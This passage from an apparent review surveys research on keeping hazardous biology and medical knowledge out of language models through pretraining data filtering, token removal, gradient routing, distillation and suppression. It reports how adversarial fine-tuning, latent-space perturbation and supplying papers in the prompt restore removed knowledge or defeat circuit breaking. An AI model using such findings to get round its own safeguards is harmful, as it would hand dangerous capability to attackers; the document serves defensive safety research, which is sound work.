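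The comparison on benign text is even more informative about Premise 3. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on WikiText had quickly undone circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Harmless text can restore only knowledge that is already in the weights, and the filtered models apparently had little to restore. A company can therefore adapt a filtered model to its own documents without accidentally restoring the hazardous knowledge.

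An attacker might also try to obtain the text that the filter removed. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the weakly filtered model and the baseline on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest. These documents restored less knowledge than the same quantity of WMDP papers, especially on the cloze test, which suggests that text a classifier marks as hazardous can still be poor material for teaching a model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues expect the gap to shrink for an attacker who has the much larger collection of everything the filter removed.

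These results support Premise 3 for models of this size. The same attack that undid circuit breaking almost at once left the filtered models short of the baseline after 10,000 steps. The results do not show that the extra effort would stop an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text. It also found that when filtered models trained on protein sequences were fine-tuned on the removed viral proteins, they regained almost all of the lost performance. Filtering may work better in combination with other methods. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that the fine-tuning needed increased more than twentyfold when they also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining.

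### Disturbing the activations

The filtered models did worst against a latent-space attack, which changes a model's activations but not its weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance at five points in the network that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbance during the test. On multiple-choice questions, the attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with LAT resisted it better. On the cloze test, the filtered models resisted the attack better than either version of circuit breaking.

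If the attack had uncovered hidden biology knowledge, it should have raised the cloze scores too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it instead strengthened general strategies for choosing among options. This is a reasonable guess, since such strategies helped so much on the original test, but nobody has tested it directly. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice result alone would conclude that filtering leaves a good deal of knowledge behind.

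### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. They tested each model closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

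The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test. On the open-book test they nearly matched the unfiltered baseline. O'Brien and colleagues note a small remaining gap, which may exist because background knowledge helps a model use a text. The open-book test gives the model exactly the right passage, which a real search tool would often fail to find.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models do worse on the open-book test, until the researchers fine-tuned them on the forget set. After that, none of the defences worked, including the combined ones. An attacker with the weights and the relevant paper can therefore defeat both safeguards. It is less clear how much such an attacker gains, since, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the paper could also read it without a model's help.

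A company that keeps its model behind an interface could make use of this weakness. It could train a single filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology papers only for approved researchers. Everyone else would get a model that has neither the knowledge nor access to the papers.

### Filtering and circuit breaking together

Filtering and circuit breaking fail under different conditions, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested them together. Models with both safeguards resisted solved examples in the prompt and latent-space attacks better than models with either one alone. Against adversarial fine-tuning, the combination was at most slightly better than filtering alone, presumably because the fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking early on and leaves only the effect of filtering.

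Combining filtering with circuit breaking can also weaken a model's general abilities. According to EleutherAI, adding circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model lowered its multiple-choice score to exactly 25%, but MMLU fell to 39.5%, more than five points below the baseline, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by nearly eight points. The weakly filtered model with circuit breaking and LAT kept its general abilities much better. It scored 30.0% on multiple choice, 23.9% on cloze and 43.5% on MMLU, so it is the more attractive choice for a developer who wants both safeguards.

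### Teaching false biology

If leaving out the facts makes a model harder to attack, teaching it wrong ones might make it harder still, because an attacker would first have to correct the errors. Anthropic researchers had already reported some success at changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the WMDP forget set. One contained altered numbers and false names for organisms, genes and chemicals, errors that a non-expert would probably miss. The other replaced so much of the content with school-level cell biology that it was close to nonsense. O'Brien and colleagues mixed these documents into the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

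Training the models on false biology documents did not work. It slightly slowed their learning of the real biology under fine-tuning, as measured by multiple choice, but on the other tests it gave no benefit and sometimes made things worse. It often raised a filtered model's score on hazardous biology. False statements should not teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary and therefore better at guessing. They also rewrote each document separately, so the documents probably contradicted each other and gave the model no consistent false account to learn. A more careful set of falsehoods might work better, but for now leaving the subject out is simpler and more effective.

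### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested the same idea at Anthropic on the broader subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch. In each pair, one model was trained on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data with the same number of examples. They describe the models only as medium-sized and do not give the share of documents they removed.

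Chen and colleagues put most of their work into the classifier, trying six methods, from a list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude answer harmful questions from WMDP and harmless science questions from MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94, and they chose it because running Claude over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

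Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude to check the documents that the small model had flagged. This should have made the filter more accurate, but models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents on which they had tested the classifiers. A good classification score is therefore not enough reason to choose a filter, since they could find the problem only by pretraining a model.

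The best filter reduced accuracy on CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Anthropic's headline figure is a 33% reduction, which measures accuracy relative to the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above, a reduction of about 33%. If the stated errors are independent standard errors, the true reduction is probably between 28% and 39%. Filtering therefore had a real effect, but it left most of the measured knowledge in place, and that knowledge was modest to begin with.

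By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the baseline's margin on multiple choice and 84% on cloze. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and questions differ, but O'Brien and colleagues did filter much more aggressively. Their lightest filter removed 28% of the margin on multiple choice, which is close to Anthropic's result. Chen and colleagues do not report removing questions that a model could answer from the options alone. If both models gained points that way, their filter may have removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

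Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code at the threshold they chose. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. Chemistry and biology scores were the first to fall when the filter became too aggressive, as expected given how close those subjects are to the forget domain.

Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their experiment partly supports Premise 2 but provides no evidence for or against Premise 3. For models with billions of parameters, the evidence for Premise 3 still comes mainly from *Deep Ignorance*, which tested only one model size and one proxy domain.

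Both experiments removed whole documents, which may be a wasteful way to remove knowledge, because much of what a model learns from hazardous papers can come from a small part of the text. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP forget set, whose papers experts had selected as hazardous. The tool then ranked the tokens by their influence on the model's performance in biosecurity. Retraining without the most influential 10% raised the model's loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when the same number of tokens was dropped at random.

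## Removing single tokens, and the effect of model size

A filter that works on whole documents wastes harmless text and can also miss hazardous passages on pages about something else. GPT-2, for example, picked up its French from French passages on English pages. One of those pages quotes a speaker who switches to French mid-sentence. A document filter could remove that French only by deleting the whole page.

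Rathi and Radford found that medicine is just as scattered in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages they trained their models on. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The other 40% contained a little medical text, and a document filter would let most of that text through. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

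### Masking and removal

They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Let m_t be 1 if the token at position t is medical and 0 if it is not. The training loss becomes

L = −Σ (1 − m_t) · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

so medical tokens add nothing to the sum, although they still appear in the context for later predictions. Removal uses the same loss but also replaces every medical token in the input with a placeholder.

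Suppose each word in "After lunch the nurse inserted the catheter and wrote a letter" is one token, and a classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical. Under loss masking, the model receives the full sentence but isn't trained to predict the three medical words. It learns to predict "nurse" from "After lunch the", and "and" from everything before it, including the medical words. Under removal, the model receives "After lunch the nurse □ □ □ and wrote a letter". It isn't trained to predict the boxes, and it has to predict "and" without any information about what the nurse did.

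Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model can still learn something about catheters from the words that tend to follow mentions of them. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

### Labelling the tokens

Text with every token labelled as medical or non-medical is scarce, so Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature tends to activate on a recognisable theme. They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.

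A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are at least four standard deviations more active on it than their average. A single feature would be too weak a sign, because some of the broad health features also activate on ordinary biochemistry. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature is active at all, and this step repeats until no more tokens are added. This lets the method mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

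Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million of their tokens to train a much smaller classifier. A word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words after it may show which meaning applies. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one running forwards through the text and one backwards, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the two models' combined activations.

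On web pages, the final token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built the same way on the larger ModernBERT-Large. The document classifier scored 0.941 at its own task, so any advantage of token filtering can't come from a more accurate classifier.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from more distant fields.

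To compare the two kinds of filter, they trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how strict each filter was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two filters raised the medical loss by the same amount, the token filter raised the biology loss less.

They express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_f / C_b

The slowdown is C_f / C_b, where C_f is the computing power used to train the filtered model and C_b is what an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

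These numbers are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. If loss is proportional to C^−α, where C is computing power, the slowdown equals (L_f / L_b)^(1/α), where L_f and L_b are the losses of the filtered and unfiltered models after the same amount of training. With α = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the slowdown is about 29 when the filtered model's loss is 1.4 times as high, and more than 6,000 when it is 2.4 times as high. The gap between slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 therefore exaggerates the difference in what the models learned.

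The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than the trend. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters, a third of the smallest size in the series. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the baseline's curve below the smallest model trained.

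Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster at medicine as they grew than the filtered models did. A large filtered model still predicts medical text better than a small filtered one, so a developer who wants to keep hazardous ability below a fixed level can't assume that filtering alone will be enough for a much larger model.

### What the models could answer

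Loss masking changes the training loss directly, so a high medical loss afterwards could overstate how much medicine the model fails to learn. Rathi and Radford therefore also had the largest models answer test questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, one for entrance to Indian medical schools and one for doctors' licences in the United States. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on the medical part of MMLU. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects didn't fall noticeably. The results were similar on a cloze version of the tests, so clues in the answer options probably don't explain them.

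The researchers also asked the models common health questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of consumer searches, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. According to the paper's text, the token-filtered models' replies were about four times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's and ten times less correct, but a figure caption gives these factors as three and up to twenty. The document-filtered model's replies worsened less. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, filtering made the models only very slightly worse.

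When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal described it as a kind of cell division.

These results are good evidence for Premise 2, that a model has no knowledge of a subject absent from its training data, at least at this size. But the smaller baselines were too weak to give useful results on the exams, so the evidence that filtering works better on larger models comes only from loss. The researchers also defined medicine mainly by the topics on the exams they planned to use. A developer filtering out a real hazard may have no such exam to define the subject's boundaries.

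### Putting the medicine back

The slowdown of 7,000 is measured against a model that starts from random weights and learns medicine as one subject among many. An attacker starts with a model that already knows English, chemistry and a good deal of biology, and can train it on medical text alone. The figure therefore does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing power to restore the knowledge.

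To test resistance directly, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its loss on medical text matched the unfiltered baseline's. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this loss in the fewest steps. They compared the filters with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations on forget-domain text toward a random point. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

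RMU began with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, about three times that of token removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps. The filtered models improved more gradually. Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and this ratio fell fastest with model size for RMU.

These results support Premise 3, that teaching a model new knowledge takes more training than recovering suppressed knowledge, but the margin for document filtering is surprisingly small. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger difference between filtering and circuit breaking. However, they measured answers to questions, whereas these results measure loss on PubMed, which can fall simply because a model learns the vocabulary and style of medical papers. The loss may therefore reach the baseline's level before the model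 has learned many of the facts.

Glarou and Jaggi have since repeated the comparison between document filtering and token removal, using the same training corpus and the same definition of medicine. They used their own classifiers and a different optimiser (the algorithm that uses the loss to update the weights). The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. They applied RMU to the document-filtered model, so the RMU column shows the combined effect of both safeguards.

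| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Token removal again lasted longer than document filtering, and its lead grew with model size, from 1.3 times as many tokens to 2.2 times. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a much larger lead of almost nine times at 1.8 billion parameters. Part of the growth with model size may come from the filter, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others.

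Their results on side effects are less favourable to token removal. At the largest model size, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. But it also removed much more medicine, so the two filters were not equally strict, and we can't tell from the experiment which would do less damage for the same effect on medicine.

In absolute terms, all these models were easy to restore. At about a billion parameters, the attack on token removal took 230,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a long novel and about 0.001% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts small. A model can therefore be thousands of times behind in pretraining compute and still catch up on this measure after very little fine-tuning.

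### Bad labels and late starts

A filter for a real hazard will probably have worse labels than a filter for medicine. To simulate this, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the classifier's decisions and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Further errors did less harm because much of the benefit was already gone.

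A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious. This removes more of the hazardous text and more harmless text too, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In experiments with stricter filters, the trade-off between medicine and other subjects improved as the models grew, although the strictest filters still made the models worse at everything. The approach suits a developer with plenty of text and computing power, and it would be harder to justify for one who is short of good data.

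The labels don't have to mark individual tokens either. The researchers trained token classifiers by giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, though they fell further behind as the models grew. In another test, they used a weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier became more accurate than the weak one that labeled its data, but the stronger document classifier became less accurate. A token filter could therefore start from rough labels on narrow subjects where no good ones exist.

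Filtering also has to start early. Models that began loss masking 40% of the way through pretraining had roughly a tenth of the slowdown of models that used it from the start. Filtering only the annealing data, after the model has trained on most of its corpus, would therefore probably give much less protection.

Rathi and Radford see a practical advantage in this. Since most of the benefit comes early, a developer could train a filtered model for the public and then teach a copy the missing subject for approved users, without starting again. They expect this to take fairly few resources for the developer but still many for an attacker. Both seem unlikely to be true if an attacker has the same text, so the difference would have to come from the developer's better access to data and computing power.

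### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

It would be better for a filtered model to decline medical questions than to answer them with nonsense, but it might need some medical knowledge to recognise them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions from HealthSearchQA and to answer ordinary instructions from Alpaca normally. They ran the training with three different random seeds and tested the models on new questions from both sets.

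The model trained with token removal refused the new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals on Alpaca. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions. In a variant where the models only had to output a single refusal token, token removal again did best, and the document-filtered model refused fewer ordinary instructions.

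Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, words such as "thrombus" have rarely appeared in the input, so they stand out. This would also explain why loss masking, which leaves those words in the input, did not give the same benefit.

If this is right, the model should have difficulty distinguishing one missing subject from another. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with 61 million parameters to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease. As expected, the classifiers worked considerably worse for token-filtered models than for the baseline, although the filtered models could still separate medicine from everything else. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious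 disease while answering those about neurology.

### How far the scaling result reaches

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also found that filtering had a larger effect on larger protein models, and it cites *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) for the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported up to a few billion parameters, but the size of the slowdown is specific to one corpus, one classifier and one subject.

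The most capable models are well beyond this scale. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from material that a search tool adds to the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. Even if the trend reversed, they think filtering would still help with a closed model, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give the developer's monitors more text to check for misuse.

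Good labels could also become scarce. The annotators in these experiments, Gemma 2 and several versions of Claude, were far more capable than the models trained on the filtered text. A developer training the most capable model of its time would have no stronger model to label the data, and would have to rely on experts, weaker models, or classifiers that are more accurate than their training labels.

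Medicine may also be unusually easy to filter token by token, because it has a distinctive vocabulary. Some hazardous skills consist largely of ordinary steps in a particular order, and a classifier that looks for hazardous words could miss all of them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem. Their classifier finds tokens about medicine, while the ideal filter would find the tokens that make a model better at medicine, including some that aren't about it.

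## Suppressing or isolating knowledge while the model trains

Filtering uses a classifier's labels only to decide which text to remove. A developer can instead train on the hazardous text, either by confining what the model learns from it to weights that are easy to delete (isolation) or by training the model not to predict it (suppression). Isolation can work even when the classifier misses some hazardous text, and suppression makes the knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning.

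### Confining a subject to removable weights

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight, so knowledge of a subject spreads across the network and is hard to remove afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing in advance where the network stores that knowledge. Backpropagation computes a gradient for each weight, which determines how training changes that weight. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. On hazardous text, the mask blocks updates outside a small chosen region, which the developer deletes after training.

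In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this method into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original method blocked gradients partway through backpropagation, which distorted the updates to other weights and still let some of the unwanted knowledge spread outside the region. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

In their larger experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each position separately. Each training step then depends on the kind of text:

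| Text | While the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Reserved weights only |
| Known not to be biology | Reserved weights are set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights |

Suppose the model reads an article about mitochondria, labelled as biology. It predicts each next token using all its weights, and backpropagation gives a gradient for every one of them. If θ_F stands for the reserved weights, θ_R for the others and η for the learning rate, the update in its simplest form is

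θ_F ← θ_F − η · ∂L/∂θ_F

θ_R ← θ_R

so only the reserved weights learn about mitochondria. The next article might be about a bridge. The model reads it with θ_F switched off, which teaches θ_R to work without the reserved weights. At the end of training, the developer sets θ_F to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each final loss into the share of the baseline's computing power that an unfiltered model would need to reach it. This share should be low for biology and high for other subjects.

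| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did much less damage to knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. It was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge, a loss equivalent to 5% of training compute (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models improved at general knowledge because they spent the same training time on fewer subjects.

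SGTM was about as durable as strict filtering. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles, the RMU model returned to the baseline's biology loss after 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model after 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models after 92 million each. The whole training corpus contained only about 137 million biology tokens, so fine-tuning took a lot of text relative to what the filter had removed.

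A model that is worse at everything might relearn biology more slowly. To check this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss was close to SGTM's, and attacked those versions. SGTM then resisted the attack about as long as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge had probably been easy to recover, but most of the resistance remained.

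### Text that the classifier misses

If the classifier were perfect, there would be little reason to prefer isolation to filtering. In a test with artificial labels, filtering removed as much knowledge as SGTM only when the classifier caught every example of the forget domain. The argument for isolation is that it can tolerate labelling mistakes, even though unlabelled hazardous text can update every weight.

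The proposed explanation is that the labelled text first makes the reserved weights good at predicting the subject. The model then already relies on those weights when it processes an unlabelled passage on the same subject, so much of the learning goes there too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they trained a model to store what it learned from predicting the word "California" along a single dimension of its activations. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although they had applied the mask only to "California".

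Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have been ordinary training data.

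Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in their largest model, which had 64 million parameters, even when they left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. The decrease with size is encouraging because larger models might have learned more from the same number of missed documents. But 64 million parameters is tiny, and Spanish is far easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

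Even without a mask, gradients from Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to the weights' size, than gradients from English text did. The other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Absorption therefore seems real, but gradient size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* provides a more realistic test with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small block of new weights to every layer for each sensitive subject and leaves the main network, or core, at roughly its normal size. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM's developers removed half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model's training data, then trained all the weights on the unlabelled data.

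With all four modules switched off, the model's loss on those subjects equalled the loss the unfiltered baseline had reached 60% of the way through training. The filtered model's loss matched the baseline's at 85%, because the filter let all the unlabelled text through. GRAM was clearly better, and 60% doesn't necessarily mean poor removal. In small models, much of the improvement on any subject comes from learning language in general, so even a model that never saw virology will predict a virology paper fairly well.

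### Several models from one training run

With isolation, one training run gives the developer two versions of the model, one with knowledge of the subject and, after deletion, one without it. The developer could serve the first to approved users and release the second. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes this as an advantage over filtering, which needs a separate run for each version unless the developer adds the missing knowledge later.

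With SGTM's standard settings, the Wikipedia model before deletion had only as much biology knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, so it would have been of little use to an approved biologist. Shilov and colleagues increased that knowledge by reserving more units and letting biology text update some of the shared weights. The full model then matched an unfiltered one trained with 70% of the compute, but deleting the reserved weights left more biology knowledge behind, equivalent to 12% of the compute instead of 1%.

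GRAM controls this trade-off with a probability, p. On a batch of virology text, training always updates the virology module but updates the core only with probability p. A higher p lets the core learn more from the subject, which helps approved users but makes the subject harder to remove. On ordinary text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it. In a small experiment on children's stories, raising p from 0 to 1 improved performance on the kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, measured as a fraction of baseline training, but also raised performance on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

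With p at one half, a GRAM model of 800 million parameters came close to the performance of five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. One of those five was trained on none of the four sensitive subjects, and each of the others was trained on one. The developer can also switch on several modules at once, which gives 16 combinations of the subjects. The model's performance on virology did not fall when the other modules were on.

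GRAM's developers also tried a simpler method, in which they trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a small set of add-on matrices for each sensitive subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when they used one subject at a time, but performance generally fell when they combined several. It also did no better than ordinary filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer who has good labels and needs only a few versions may therefore not need gradient routing.

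The fine-tuning attack used 512 passages, about half a million tokens, for each removed subject and repeated them up to 200 times. GRAM held up about as well as filtering and clearly better than a post-training unlearning method. The pattern was the same with the children's stories, where a smaller attack raised performance on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for unlearning.

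GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, all these results measure loss, and GRAM's developers do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would blur the separation between the core and the modules. They also expect GRAM to be a significant engineering burden in production.

### Distilling an unlearned model

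An unlearned model can keep knowledge in its weights that rarely appears in its answers. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues applied this to a model that had already been through unlearning. In its basic form, the student minimises

L = Σ D( p_teacher(· | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ‖ p_student(· | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

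where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The student starts with random weights, so it can learn from the teacher only through those probabilities. If the teacher produces nonsense about virology, the student learns to produce nonsense too, and nothing in its training rewards storing the right answers. An attacker who fine-tunes the student would have to teach it the facts, as with a filtered model.

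This works only if the teacher's outputs contain none of the knowledge, on any text used for distillation. Refusal training would be a poor starting point, because a model that declines questions about viruses might still continue a virology paper accurately, and the student would learn from the continuation.

Distillation also takes much more compute than ordinary unlearning. By the usual estimate, which Glarou and Jaggi use, a training step takes about a third more compute when another model of the same size also has to process the text. Distilling for as long as the original pretraining would therefore take about 1.3 times the compute of that pretraining run, on top of the compute used to train the teacher. A smaller student or a shorter run would take less. The method would make most sense for a developer who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one for release, and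 it doesn't require labelling the whole pretraining corpus.

### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses the text removed by filtering to make the subject harder to learn later. To filter out medicine, they removed the documents with the highest medical scores until they had cut 20% of all tokens. Every 50 pretraining steps, they added one step that raised the model's loss on the highest-scoring part of the removed text, equal to 5% of the corpus.

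In simplified form, the two updates are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; B)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(θ; B_F)

where B is a batch from the filtered corpus, B_F is a batch of removed medical text, and L is the average next-token loss. The constant c sets the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, since the weights move in the direction that makes the medical text less likely. Used on a finished model, gradient ascent tends to damage general abilities, but here the ordinary steps in between keep training them.

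The table gives results for the largest model, which had 1.03 billion parameters. The first column is the number of PubMed tokens an attacker needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. The other columns show how much each method raised the loss above the baseline's on correct answers to test questions, before the attack.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
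| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering and 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. Most of its harm to biology came from the filter. This harm was greater in the smallest DETER model, at +1.01, but Glarou and Jaggi also used stronger suppression for that model (c = 5 instead of 3). The extra steps added about 2% to training compute but increased memory use by roughly a third to a half.

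Glarou and Jaggi compared suppression during and after pretraining at 521 million parameters. For the later version, they applied gradient ascent on the same documents to a finished filtered model, with an extra term to protect its other abilities. This raised the fine-tuning needed by 6% over filtering alone, while suppression during pretraining raised it 13.5 times, with a similar effect on general loss. The later version had also suppressed medicine much less before fine-tuning, so the comparison does not completely isolate timing. But it suggests that developers can suppress knowledge much more strongly during pretraining without ruining the model.

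Glarou and Jaggi do not know why the effect lasts, but the high medical loss that suppression produces can't be the whole explanation. Their optimiser keeps running statistics about past gradients, normally with separate statistics for ordinary and suppression steps. When they shared the statistics in a model with 113 million parameters, its PubMed loss rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so the medical knowledge was no harder to restore. Sharing also made the model far less useful, as its biology loss rose by 25.6 instead of 0.6.

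### When suppression should start

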